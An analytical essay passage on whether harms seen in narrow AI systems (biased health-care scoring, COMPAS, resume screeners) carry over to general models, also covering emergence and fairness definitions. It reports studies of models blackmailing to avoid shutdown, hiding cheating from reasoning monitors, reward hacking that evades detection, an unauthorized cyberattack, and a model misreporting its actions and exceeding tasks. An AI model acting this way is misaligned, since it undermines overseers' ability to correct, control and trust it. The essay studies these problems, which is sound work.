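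One objection to the biological analogy is that the phage group already knew a good deal about the organisms it wanted to explain, so its members could look for mechanisms in viruses that might also exist in people. By contrast, nobody has seen an advanced general system. A closer comparison would be an alien biologist who studies *E. coli* to predict what humans are like, and who might wrongly conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

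This is a strong objection to forecasts about advanced systems, though not to claims about current models. Steinhardt partly answers it. He concedes that all living things share an ancestry that neural networks lack, but points out that this did not make it obvious beforehand that studying viruses would be valuable. Advanced systems may also share a kind of ancestry with current ones, if companies build them with methods developed from today's.

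His comparison raises a further difficulty for research on social harm. He notes that findings in economics are notorious for failing outside the setting where researchers obtained them, and expects machine learning to behave more like physics or biology because controlled experiments are so easy to run. Retraining a model on a new target is one such experiment. But the $1,801 gap is a fact about American health care, and no experiment on software would have revealed it. Findings about bias usually combine a fact about machines with a fact about a society, and the social part may well generalize as poorly as findings in economics do.

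### What planning changes

Two harms can fit the same description without sharing a mechanism. The health-care software ranked existing patients. It could not raise anyone's bills, and its bias came from a gap between cost and need that was already in the records. An agent chooses among actions, and training reinforces whichever ones raise the reward, including ones nobody foresaw. This is how the boat-racing program ended up in the lagoon. An agent that can plan might even interfere with how its reward is measured.

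A test that detects a harm in a narrow system may not detect it in a more advanced one. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias by comparing scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, and the scores would have been the same whether or not anyone was checking. An agent that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. Steinhardt accepts this limit. He thinks that nobody could rely on measurements of a system that was much smarter than people and deliberately hid its workings, and that the main task is to avoid building one.

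It also affects the remedy. The manufacturer's new target removed most of the bias while the rest of the software stayed the same. A better reward can improve an agent too, but the agent will then pursue the new reward, which may also have gaps the developer has not noticed.

The other causes vary in how well they carry over:

| Cause | In a narrow system | In a more general system | Is the mechanism the same? |
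|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | Crime records that reflect heavier policing of some groups | Hateful or dangerous text in a language model's training data | Partly |
| Stand-in objective | Cost used for need | Reward used for intended behaviour | Partly, since an agent can exploit the gap |
| Opacity | A company keeps its data and methods secret | Developers cannot fully explain how their own model works | Mostly not |
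| Hasty deployment | Dutch fraud profiles | The Bing chatbot | Largely |

"Opacity" covers two problems that have little in common. Access to the company's data was enough to explain the health-care score, but a large neural network is hard to interpret even with full access to it. Skewed data is a more similar problem across narrow and general systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training data contains both. Even so, these harms may develop differently. A model needs little skill to produce a slur, but its bomb-making instructions are dangerous only if they are correct, so that risk should grow as models improve.

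The argument from shared causes is therefore strongest for harms caused by organisations, because managers will probably go on choosing convenient measures and releasing products early, whatever the product is. It is much weaker for harms that arise inside the system, where an agent's ability to plan can change both the harm and how to detect it.

### Ordinary harms that add up

Present harms could also contribute to catastrophe by accumulating, even if they share no mechanism with it. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. The "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes an existential catastrophe in a single abrupt event, as in the paperclip story. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

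She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe the steps. A local disturbance spreads along the connections between, say, financial markets and governments, and feedback amplifies it. Past some threshold, another small shock can cause a sudden and drastic change.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system in the story could have caused the catastrophe alone.

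The health-care case includes a small example of one harm contributing to another. Obermeyer and colleagues note that Black patients trust the health system less, which some studies trace partly to the revelations about the Tuskegee study, an American experiment decades ago in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Patients who mistrust the system use less care, so their costs are lower and the software gives them lower scores, which can reduce their chance of extra nursing.

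That is still far from the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the damage is permanent. She also responds to the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to predict, suggesting that regulators could monitor for warning signs and researchers could run simulations. She leaves both to future work, so for now the hypothesis has a plausible story behind it but no estimate of how likely it is.

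Discrimination also plays a fairly small part in that story, as one of several background injustices, while the trigger is a cyberattack. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. Her account gives people who worry about catastrophe a reason to take some present harms more seriously, but that reason is stronger for disinformation and insecure infrastructure than for a biased hiring tool.

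### A broad definition of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased health software would then count as safety research, and so would work on agents that resist human control. They object to definitions that confine the field to catastrophic risks from future systems or treat it as a branch of engineering.

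They ask which definition would best explain what existing safety research has in common and help reduce harm. They observe that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that methods such as interpretability apply to many kinds of risk. On reducing harm, they argue that a narrow definition makes funders and policymakers overlook good projects only because the harm is already occurring or limited in scale.

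Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that, under a catastrophe-only definition, experiments on today's models would count as safety research only if their lessons applied to later models. They think the plausibility of this assumption varies from case to case. Their own definition does not require it, because preventing harm now is enough.

That makes the proposal easier to defend, but someone can accept the definition without accepting that findings about narrow systems carry over to general ones. Cardiologists and oncologists both try to prevent death, but a finding about hearts may not apply to tumours. Critics may also worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on those risks would still receive priority wherever it promised to reduce harm the most, though they suspect that this would often not be the case. Their reply probably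 won't reassure someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility.

Their practical recommendations are fairly modest. Researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same venues, AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and people who study deception by AI should draw on existing research into misinformation.

### Cooperation without agreement on the reasons

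Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits of AI companies to guard against both kinds of harm. Audits have already exposed bias in face recognition, and Brauner and Chan think future ones could catch systems that subvert human control or copy themselves without permission. They also want public oversight of the computing power and data that go into AI, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects.

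People can support such measures without accepting the argument from shared causes. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure and leave their deeper disagreements unresolved. This suits urgent problems where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as something such agreements have made possible. One disagreement they would set aside is whether the failures of present systems can be treated as small-scale versions of later problems.

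Stix and Maas propose four areas for cooperation: setting norms for publishing research that others could misuse, setting rules on military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting citizens from opaque forms of control. Two groups can support the same law on disinformation, for example, even if one wants to protect the next election and the other wants to preserve society's ability to respond to a future catastrophe. They also cite the scientists who campaigned against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty by agreeing on concrete policy goals.

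Stix and Maas acknowledge that this kind of agreement has drawbacks. It may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out where the parties' reasons diverge. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that hides the disagreement without requiring anyone to do anything.

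An agreement on audits could avoid that vagueness by specifying what auditors may see. Obermeyer and colleagues could find both the bias and its cause because they had access to the system's data, objective and outputs, and auditors of an agent would want at least as much. The two sides would still need different tests, because comparing outcomes by race would not reveal an agent that behaves well only when someone is watching.

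## The view that advanced systems bring harms narrow systems cannot show

COMPAS could not tell when someone was observing it, so it could not have behaved well only when observed. Auditing it would not have taught anyone about concealment. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that certain harms depend on abilities narrow systems lack, such as planning, holding a conversation or operating other software, and that no study of narrow systems could have found those harms.

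Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, defined an issue as long-term if it appears only with far more advanced AI, or if such AI makes it much more widespread or serious. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite this definition. Researchers could not have found the first kind of harm in older studies, but they may have seen the second kind in a mild form and underestimated it.

Someone can hold this view and still accept that other harms found in narrow systems also occur in advanced ones. A language model that screens job applications could disfavour older applicants, as purpose-built software might. It could also tell the recruiter that it had read every application when it had read only half. On this view, a list of harms drawn from narrow systems is incomplete, which is easier to defend than saying the list is wrong.

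### How more of the same becomes something different

Steinhardt expects many empirical findings to hold as AI systems grow, but also expects growth to produce new kinds of behaviour. He takes the idea from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that changes in quantity can lead to phenomena that differ in kind. Uranium, for example, sustains a chain reaction only when there is a large enough mass of it.

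Machine translation is a similar case from the history of AI. The idea of using statistics to translate languages dates from 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model, which learned from 2.87 million sentences, until 1988. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Cheaper storage let engineers replace hand-written rules with learning from examples, instead of just building larger versions of the rule-based systems.

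Steinhardt's most striking case is "grokking", which researchers reported in 2021. They trained a neural network on small mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 steps of training, it solved every puzzle it had trained on but almost no new ones. After about 100,000 steps it began to do better on new puzzles, and by a million steps it solved nearly all of them. An observer who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

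Steinhardt dates four breaks in AI trends to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He concludes that such breaks are becoming more frequent, so anyone who predicts AI by extending trends should expect more of them. He admits that his list probably favours recent and memorable cases, and four examples are too few to establish a rate. All four are also gains in ability, and linking them to new harms requires showing that a particular ability makes a particular harm possible.

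Researchers can now study five harms that work on narrow systems leaves out: pursuing goals that nobody intended, deceiving people, going beyond the authorised task, changing behaviour in response to what is measured, and spreading a flaw from one task to others. By comparison, a traditional résumé screener, which reads a job application and returns a score, cannot do any of these things.

### Pursuing goals nobody intended

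A developer can give a résumé screener the wrong target, just as the health-care company predicted patients' costs when it wanted to predict their needs. The program will then rank people badly, but unlike an AI agent, it cannot edit an application or write to an applicant to reach its target.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses reward if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The monitor misses some violations. Breaking the rule raises the agent's expected reward whenever the extra reward from doing so exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

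Suppose, using made-up numbers, that success earns 10 points and a detected violation loses 20. The permitted method works 40% of the time, so it earns 4 points on average. A forbidden method works 90% of the time, and the monitor catches it one time in five, so it earns 9 minus 4, or 5 points. Training therefore favours the forbidden method. It also favours whatever makes that method harder to detect, because if the monitor catches only one violation in ten, the average rises to 7. Raising the penalty to 30 points would cut the forbidden method's average to 3 at the original detection rate, below the permitted method's 4, but at the halved rate it would still average 6.

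Baum argues that better monitors help but still leave developers in a contest with the systems they train. He also argues that separate training in good behaviour may not be enough, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training may learn to follow the rules only during the behaviour training. Baum reasons from incentives rather than experiments, and he does not say how often real training runs meet these conditions. He does, however, start from a real event, the Hugging Face incident (named after a company that hosts AI models), in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards to tighten network controls, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training.

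Experiments have also produced unintended behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and adds cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The researchers staged the blackmail scenarios, so the results show what a model can do under pressure but not how often blackmail happens in real offices.

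### Deceiving users and exceeding the task

A résumé screener's score can mislead a recruiter, but the program cannot lie about its own conduct because it doesn't report on it. It also cannot exceed its instructions, because it only produces scores. A model that carries out a long task for someone could do either, because it reports on what it did and constantly has to decide whether to ask before going further.

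Both problems contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview by saying that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

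The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. That fits the argument well, since a model that can finish a task alone has more chances to overstep and more work to report on. But OpenAI has released few details of the tests, and one model is not enough evidence that greater ability caused the regression.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These harms needed general abilities to appear at all, but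 have not grown steadily with those abilities. They seem to depend at least as much on how a company trains each model.

### Changing in response to what is measured

Like the health-care software, a résumé screener gives the same score whether or not anyone is checking. Applicants may adapt by filling their résumés with the keywords it rewards, but the software itself does not adapt to them. If the developer retrains it to pass an audit, it can learn to satisfy the audit's formula while remaining unfair in other ways. However, it does not produce an account of its own work that retraining could make less truthful.

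Many general-purpose models do produce such a commentary. They write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and concern a small training run that was not part of any production model.

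During training, words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of its solutions that usually accompany cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention cheating less.

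An auditor who counted mentions of cheating would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The result is less alarming than it might be, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its cheats at the end, so its reasoning was still worth reading. The result also required no plan to deceive anyone, because the penalty discouraged certain words and training removed some of them.

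Other experiments suggest that models respond to the prospect of being checked as well as to penalties in training. *Why do models task game* reports that how much DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited loopholes in its tasks depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and the points available for partial success. This rules out a fixed habit, at least in that model, though such cases need not all involve an intention to mislead.

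### Spreading a flaw from one task to others

If a résumé screener learns a bad rule, the damage stays within hiring, because the program has no other tasks. People can copy it into other products, but bad training on résumés can't give it a new fault in medicine. A general-purpose model uses the same network for every task, so training on one can change its behaviour on all of them.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported one such case in *Emergent Misalignment* and later in *Nature*. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model unrelated, open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might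 try.

On eight questions that the researchers had selected, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and recommendations of dangerous activities. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%, which is probably a fairer guide to how widely its behavior changed. In the *Nature* version, the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%.

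In the comparison groups, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The effect therefore depended on the setting of the faulty code, in which the assistant was harming a user who trusted it. One plausible explanation is that training strengthened a general tendency to act like a malicious assistant, which then showed in every topic. OpenAI researchers later found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and helped control the effect. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to largely reverse it.

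Developers rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, so researchers later tested whether the effect could arise by itself. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews several of these studies, which had mixed results. Anthropic found that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more likely to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and fake good behaviour. Diverse safety training counteracted this, as did a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work on open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

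A flaw can also spread from trivial cases to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little damage. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious damage rose from 28% to 78%. The increase was greater for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which made it easier for the cheating to carry over than it would be between very different real-world tasks.

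The effect does not require a large model, however. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice. It appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The harm depends more on breadth than on advanced skill, so it fits poorly with a definition like Brundage's, but it is a good example of a harm that single-purpose software could not have revealed.

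### Whether sudden jumps come from the measure

Steinhardt's argument relies on growth producing something new, and one group of critics doubts that this happens as abruptly as people think. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers.

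Suppose a model has to write an answer of ten symbols and a grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. Steady progress on single symbols then looks like a sudden breakthrough:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
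|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a smooth rise. They also found that in a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. They then made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

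This finding is a good reason to distrust graphs with a sudden bend, but it has only a limited effect on the argument about harm. Steinhardt counts gradual changes as emergence too, as long as the result differs in kind, and reserves the term "phase transition" for sharp changes. All-or-nothing scores are also sometimes the right ones. A break-in that takes ten steps succeeds only if every step does, so the right-hand column of the table measures the outcome that matters to the computer's owner. Tracking the left-hand column could have given some warning of the danger, but only to someone who knew in advance which steps to track.

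The dispute also concerns small and large models of the same type. A résumé screener is not a small language model, and a scoring rule that gives partial credit would not reveal a slight tendency to deceive recruiters. So Schaeffer and colleagues' objection matters more for forecasting later models from today's than for comparing narrow systems with general-purpose models.

### Narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe

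Another objection is that the new abilities that bring new harms do not have to be general. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological skills, and that damaging cyberattacks do not require general intelligence either. Progress in AI has been uneven, so the first society-wide risks may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

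There is some direct evidence for this. In 2022 the drug-discovery researcher Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment in which they changed their company's drug-design software to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Proposing a molecule is much easier than making it, but the program's only capability was still dangerous. More recently, Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

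Some of Transformer's other examples support the point less well. It cites GPT-4o's flattery of users, which may have played a part in several suicides, as a harm from a particular ability. That is fair, but GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and people confided in it partly because they could talk to it about anything.

Narrow tools can also do damage without anyone misusing them. A commenter on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* argues that organisations which pursue easily measured goals tend to outcompete those whose goals are harder to measure. AI could make organisations better at pursuing measurable goals, and society could drift towards what is easy to count, such as sales or clicks, even if no single system has aims of its own. The commenter thinks it matters little whether the AI is also pursuing the measured goal.

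These cases show that narrow systems can be dangerous, and they weaken any version of the argument that depends on generality itself. They do not weaken a more careful version, which holds that a system can cause a harm only if it has the particular ability that harm requires. Neither COMPAS nor a face classifier could design a poison or plan a cyberattack, so studies of bias in such software would have missed the danger from the drug-discovery program, as they would have missed deception. Transformer's article also makes an exception for loss of human control, which it treats as a risk that does depend on AGI.

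### Thought experiments as evidence

Much of the case about systems that nobody has built rests on stories such as Bostrom's paperclip maker, which many machine-learning researchers give little weight. A story can be vivid and consistent without being likely, and its author can choose convenient assumptions because there is no data to check them against. People also remember the stories that came true and forget the rest, so there is no reliable count of how often such stories have been right.

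Steinhardt defends a limited role for thought experiments. He compares future systems with current ones, with humans, and with the ideal systems of thought experiments, and thinks each comparison can correct the others. He estimates that most people in his field rely 95% on empirical work and 5% on philosophical argument when they make predictions. He would like the split to be closer to even, and puts himself at 70–30. One reader of his essay objected that all his evidence for sudden changes came from empirical research, and that he had given no case in which philosophers had predicted better. Steinhardt answered that he had claimed only that both approaches had strengths and limitations, not that philosophy was superior. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves open whether philosophers have ever predicted better.

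The view's predictions have since held up better than the sceptics might have expected, but only in outline. In 2014, Bostrom described how a system might behave well while it was weak and under observation, then stop once it was strong enough. Models that behave differently when they expect to be checked are a mild version of this. The details have often been wrong. In popular retellings of the paperclip story, the machine takes its instructions too literally. Current models usually understand what people mean, and Baum worries about a model that can explain a safety rule well but breaks it anyway. Google's model became less open about its cheating because its developers had set up the penalty incorrectly, not because it had a long-term plan.

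## The view that general systems cannot be assessed as narrow ones are

In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but cannot properly test one that has no defined use. They therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead of trying to build AGI. Their view conflicts with the usual assumption, in debates about which harms carry over to general systems, that researchers could test those systems for the harms.

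Gebru called for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" in a talk at Stanford University, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). She doubted that companies could build one model for everything, and asked whether people would want such a model even if companies could build it.

The article is better known for its other thesis, that seven ideologies popular in Silicon Valley, whose names form the acronym "TESCREAL", drive the pursuit of AGI and have their roots in eugenics. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. But someone could reject this history entirely and still doubt that anyone can test a system meant to do everything.

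### Why a defined use makes testing easier

Suppose a bank checks its loan software against 1,000 past loans picked at random. If the software gets 5% wrong, its true error rate for borrowers like these is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of that.

The calculation works because the bank has a list of the kind of cases its software will face. A company about to release a chatbot has no such list. It can make up 1,000 requests and count the bad answers, but the result describes only those requests, and people may ask for something quite different once they have the product.

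Gebru and Torres apply the argument to existing systems as well as to AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary with the same title as their article, quotes them as calling existing systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". But general-purpose AI, unlike AGI, already exists (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A chatbot has plenty of behaviour to test, and the difficulty is knowing which parts matter.

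One of their examples is Galactica, a language model from Meta. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Within three days, users had used it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta had withdrawn the public demonstration. This is better evidence that Meta released Galactica hastily than that the model could not be tested. Summarising a paper is a defined task, and Meta could have compared the summaries with the papers, although the unspecified abilities covered by "and more" are harder to check.

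*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a related argument about policing. Developers of a narrow system had to choose its task, its data sources and which behaviour to measure, so outsiders could in principle inspect those choices. A police force can start using a general-purpose model without making any of these choices. To check the model, it has to do something close to original research, because most evidence on predictive policing concerns separate, well-defined tasks.

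Narrow systems do differ from general ones in having a defined task, but the argument overstates how easily they can be assessed. A defined task makes a good test possible, though somebody still has to think of the test and run it. The health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a well-defined task, but it was the wrong one, and hospitals used the product widely before outside researchers documented the bias.

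*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". It draws on system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from whole systems and the people around them. More general systems are used in more complicated settings, each with its own hazards, and complicated software that nobody fully understands has contributed to accidents before. The paper's practical advice is milder. It suggests that a simpler model may be better in many safety-critical settings, which is sensible wherever a simpler model can do the job.

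### "AGI" as a research goal

If nobody can say what a general system is for, it may also be hard to say when someone has built one. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the concept of AGI is too vague and contested to guide research. If researchers have not specified a goal, they can interpret almost any result as progress, and no experiment can show that they are getting no closer.

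A single company can use very different definitions of AGI. OpenAI publicly defines it in terms of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". But according to press reports from December 2024, its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure with a product that did a few things extremely well.

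Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight meanings that researchers have given to "generality". These include handling a variety of tasks, handling tasks absent from the training data, and accepting many kinds of input. Relying on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions creates what they call "generality debt". The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. For example, a company that releases a model without deciding what it is for leaves hospitals and employers to work out what to test.

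Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. They think that a single goal for the whole field conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the term will attract hype however carefully researchers define it. But they treat the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues as a serious attempt at a definition, and admit that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the problems.

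The ten-ability test that Hendrycks and colleagues published, also in 2025, partly resolves the complaint about vagueness, because a system can clearly fail it. However, giving all ten abilities equal weight is a value judgement, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to make such judgements openly. Their criticism is also more about what researchers should build than what they can test, since an auditor can count a chatbot's mistakes without a definition of AGI.

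### Fairness through ignorance

The most detailed case against general assessment concerns fairness. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) examined whether a general-purpose large language model (LLM) could satisfy the main technical definitions of fairness. Researchers had developed these definitions largely for structured data and specific uses, such as lending and criminal justice. Anthis and colleagues concluded that each definition either does not logically extend to general-purpose models or is infeasible to apply to them. They want more research on making such models fairer, and did not conclude that companies should stop building them.

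One definition of fairness, called fairness through unawareness, holds that a system is fair if it does not receive sensitive information such as a person's gender. In 2019, married couples noticed that Apple's credit card gave wives much lower limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

A lender can delete a column of personal data, but a language model learns from ordinary text, which is full of personal information. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, a reader can no longer work out that she went to Brazil. Other clues are subtler. People of lower social status tend to use first-person pronouns more often, and language models can guess personal characteristics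 from someone's Reddit posts.

So a language model cannot meet this standard, but meeting it does little to prevent harm in narrow systems. For example, the health-care software did not use race as an input but still underestimated the needs of Black patients.

### Three kinds of equal treatment

Group fairness compares how a system treats whole groups. It has several versions, of which three are especially common. For a lender that approves or rejects applicants, they require the following:

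- equal selection rates, or "demographic parity": the lender approves the same share of each group;
- equal error rates, or "equalized odds": it approves the same share of each group's qualified applicants, and the same share of each group's unqualified applicants;
- equal precision, a form of "calibration": among the people it approves, the same share of each group is qualified.

All three sound reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose a lender uses a classifier in two regions, and it approves 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group. In region 1, half of each group is qualified. In region 2, 60% of group A is qualified but only 30% of group B.

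| | Region 1, group A | Region 1, group B | Region 2, group A | Region 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that is qualified | 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Qualified people approved | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unqualified people approved | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All people approved | 50% | 50% | 56% | 38% |
| Approved people who are qualified | 80% | 80% | 86% | 63% |

Of 100 people from group A in region 2, 60 are qualified and 40 are not. The classifier approves 48 of the qualified people and 8 of the others, for a total of 56. Of 100 people from group B, it approves 24 who are qualified and 14 who are not, for a total of 38. The same software satisfies all three definitions in region 1. In region 2 the error rates are still equal, but the selection rates and the precision are not.

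The lender could try to fix this by approving 56% of group B as well. If it still approved 24 of the 30 qualified people, it would have to approve 32 (46%) of the 70 unqualified ones, compared with 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal. Precision in group B would fall to 43%. If the lender then used the new rule in region 1, it would approve 63% of group B and only 50% of group A.

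Conflicts like this arise whenever the groups differ in how many of their members are qualified and the classifier makes mistakes. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier proofs that several of these measures cannot all hold in realistic conditions, even approximately. ProPublica and Northpointe ran into the same conflict over COMPAS. Narrow systems therefore cannot satisfy every measure either, and their owners have to choose one.

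Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that even one such measure is unattainable for general-purpose models. They rely partly on Lechner and colleagues (2021), who showed that no model can be fair across all the populations it might serve unless it is trivial, such as one that approves everybody.

The invented classifier is not a real counterexample, because its error rates are equal in both regions only by assumption. A real classifier relies on clues, and a clue can mean different things in different places. For example, a short credit history might be a warning sign among lifelong residents of a country but mean very little among recent immigrants.

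### Which population?

All three measures require a list of people to compare. A bank can use its applicants, and a court can use the defendants in its county. Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear what the list would be for a language model. The text it learned from is not a table of people and their characteristics, and its users have little in common.

A fairness assessment that covered only the model's users would leave out many of the people who could be treated unfairly. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank 500 applicants counts as one user, and the applicants may never use the software. Covering everyone affected by the model would include them, but nobody could list all those people.

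An average over all uses would also be misleading. Suppose a model favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. Its overall selection rates for men and women could be equal, even though it was unfair to women in engineering and to men in nursing.

The relevant characteristics also change from one use to another, and combinations of them matter. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations. For each use, an auditor would need enough people in every combination to measure a difference.

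A narrow product can have the same problem if its maker sells it in many places. Anthis and colleagues note that researchers interviewing people who work on conventional AI systems have already found this problem to be a substantial challenge. But unlike the maker of a general system, a lender can usually say whom it lends to, and can hire an auditor who knows the region.

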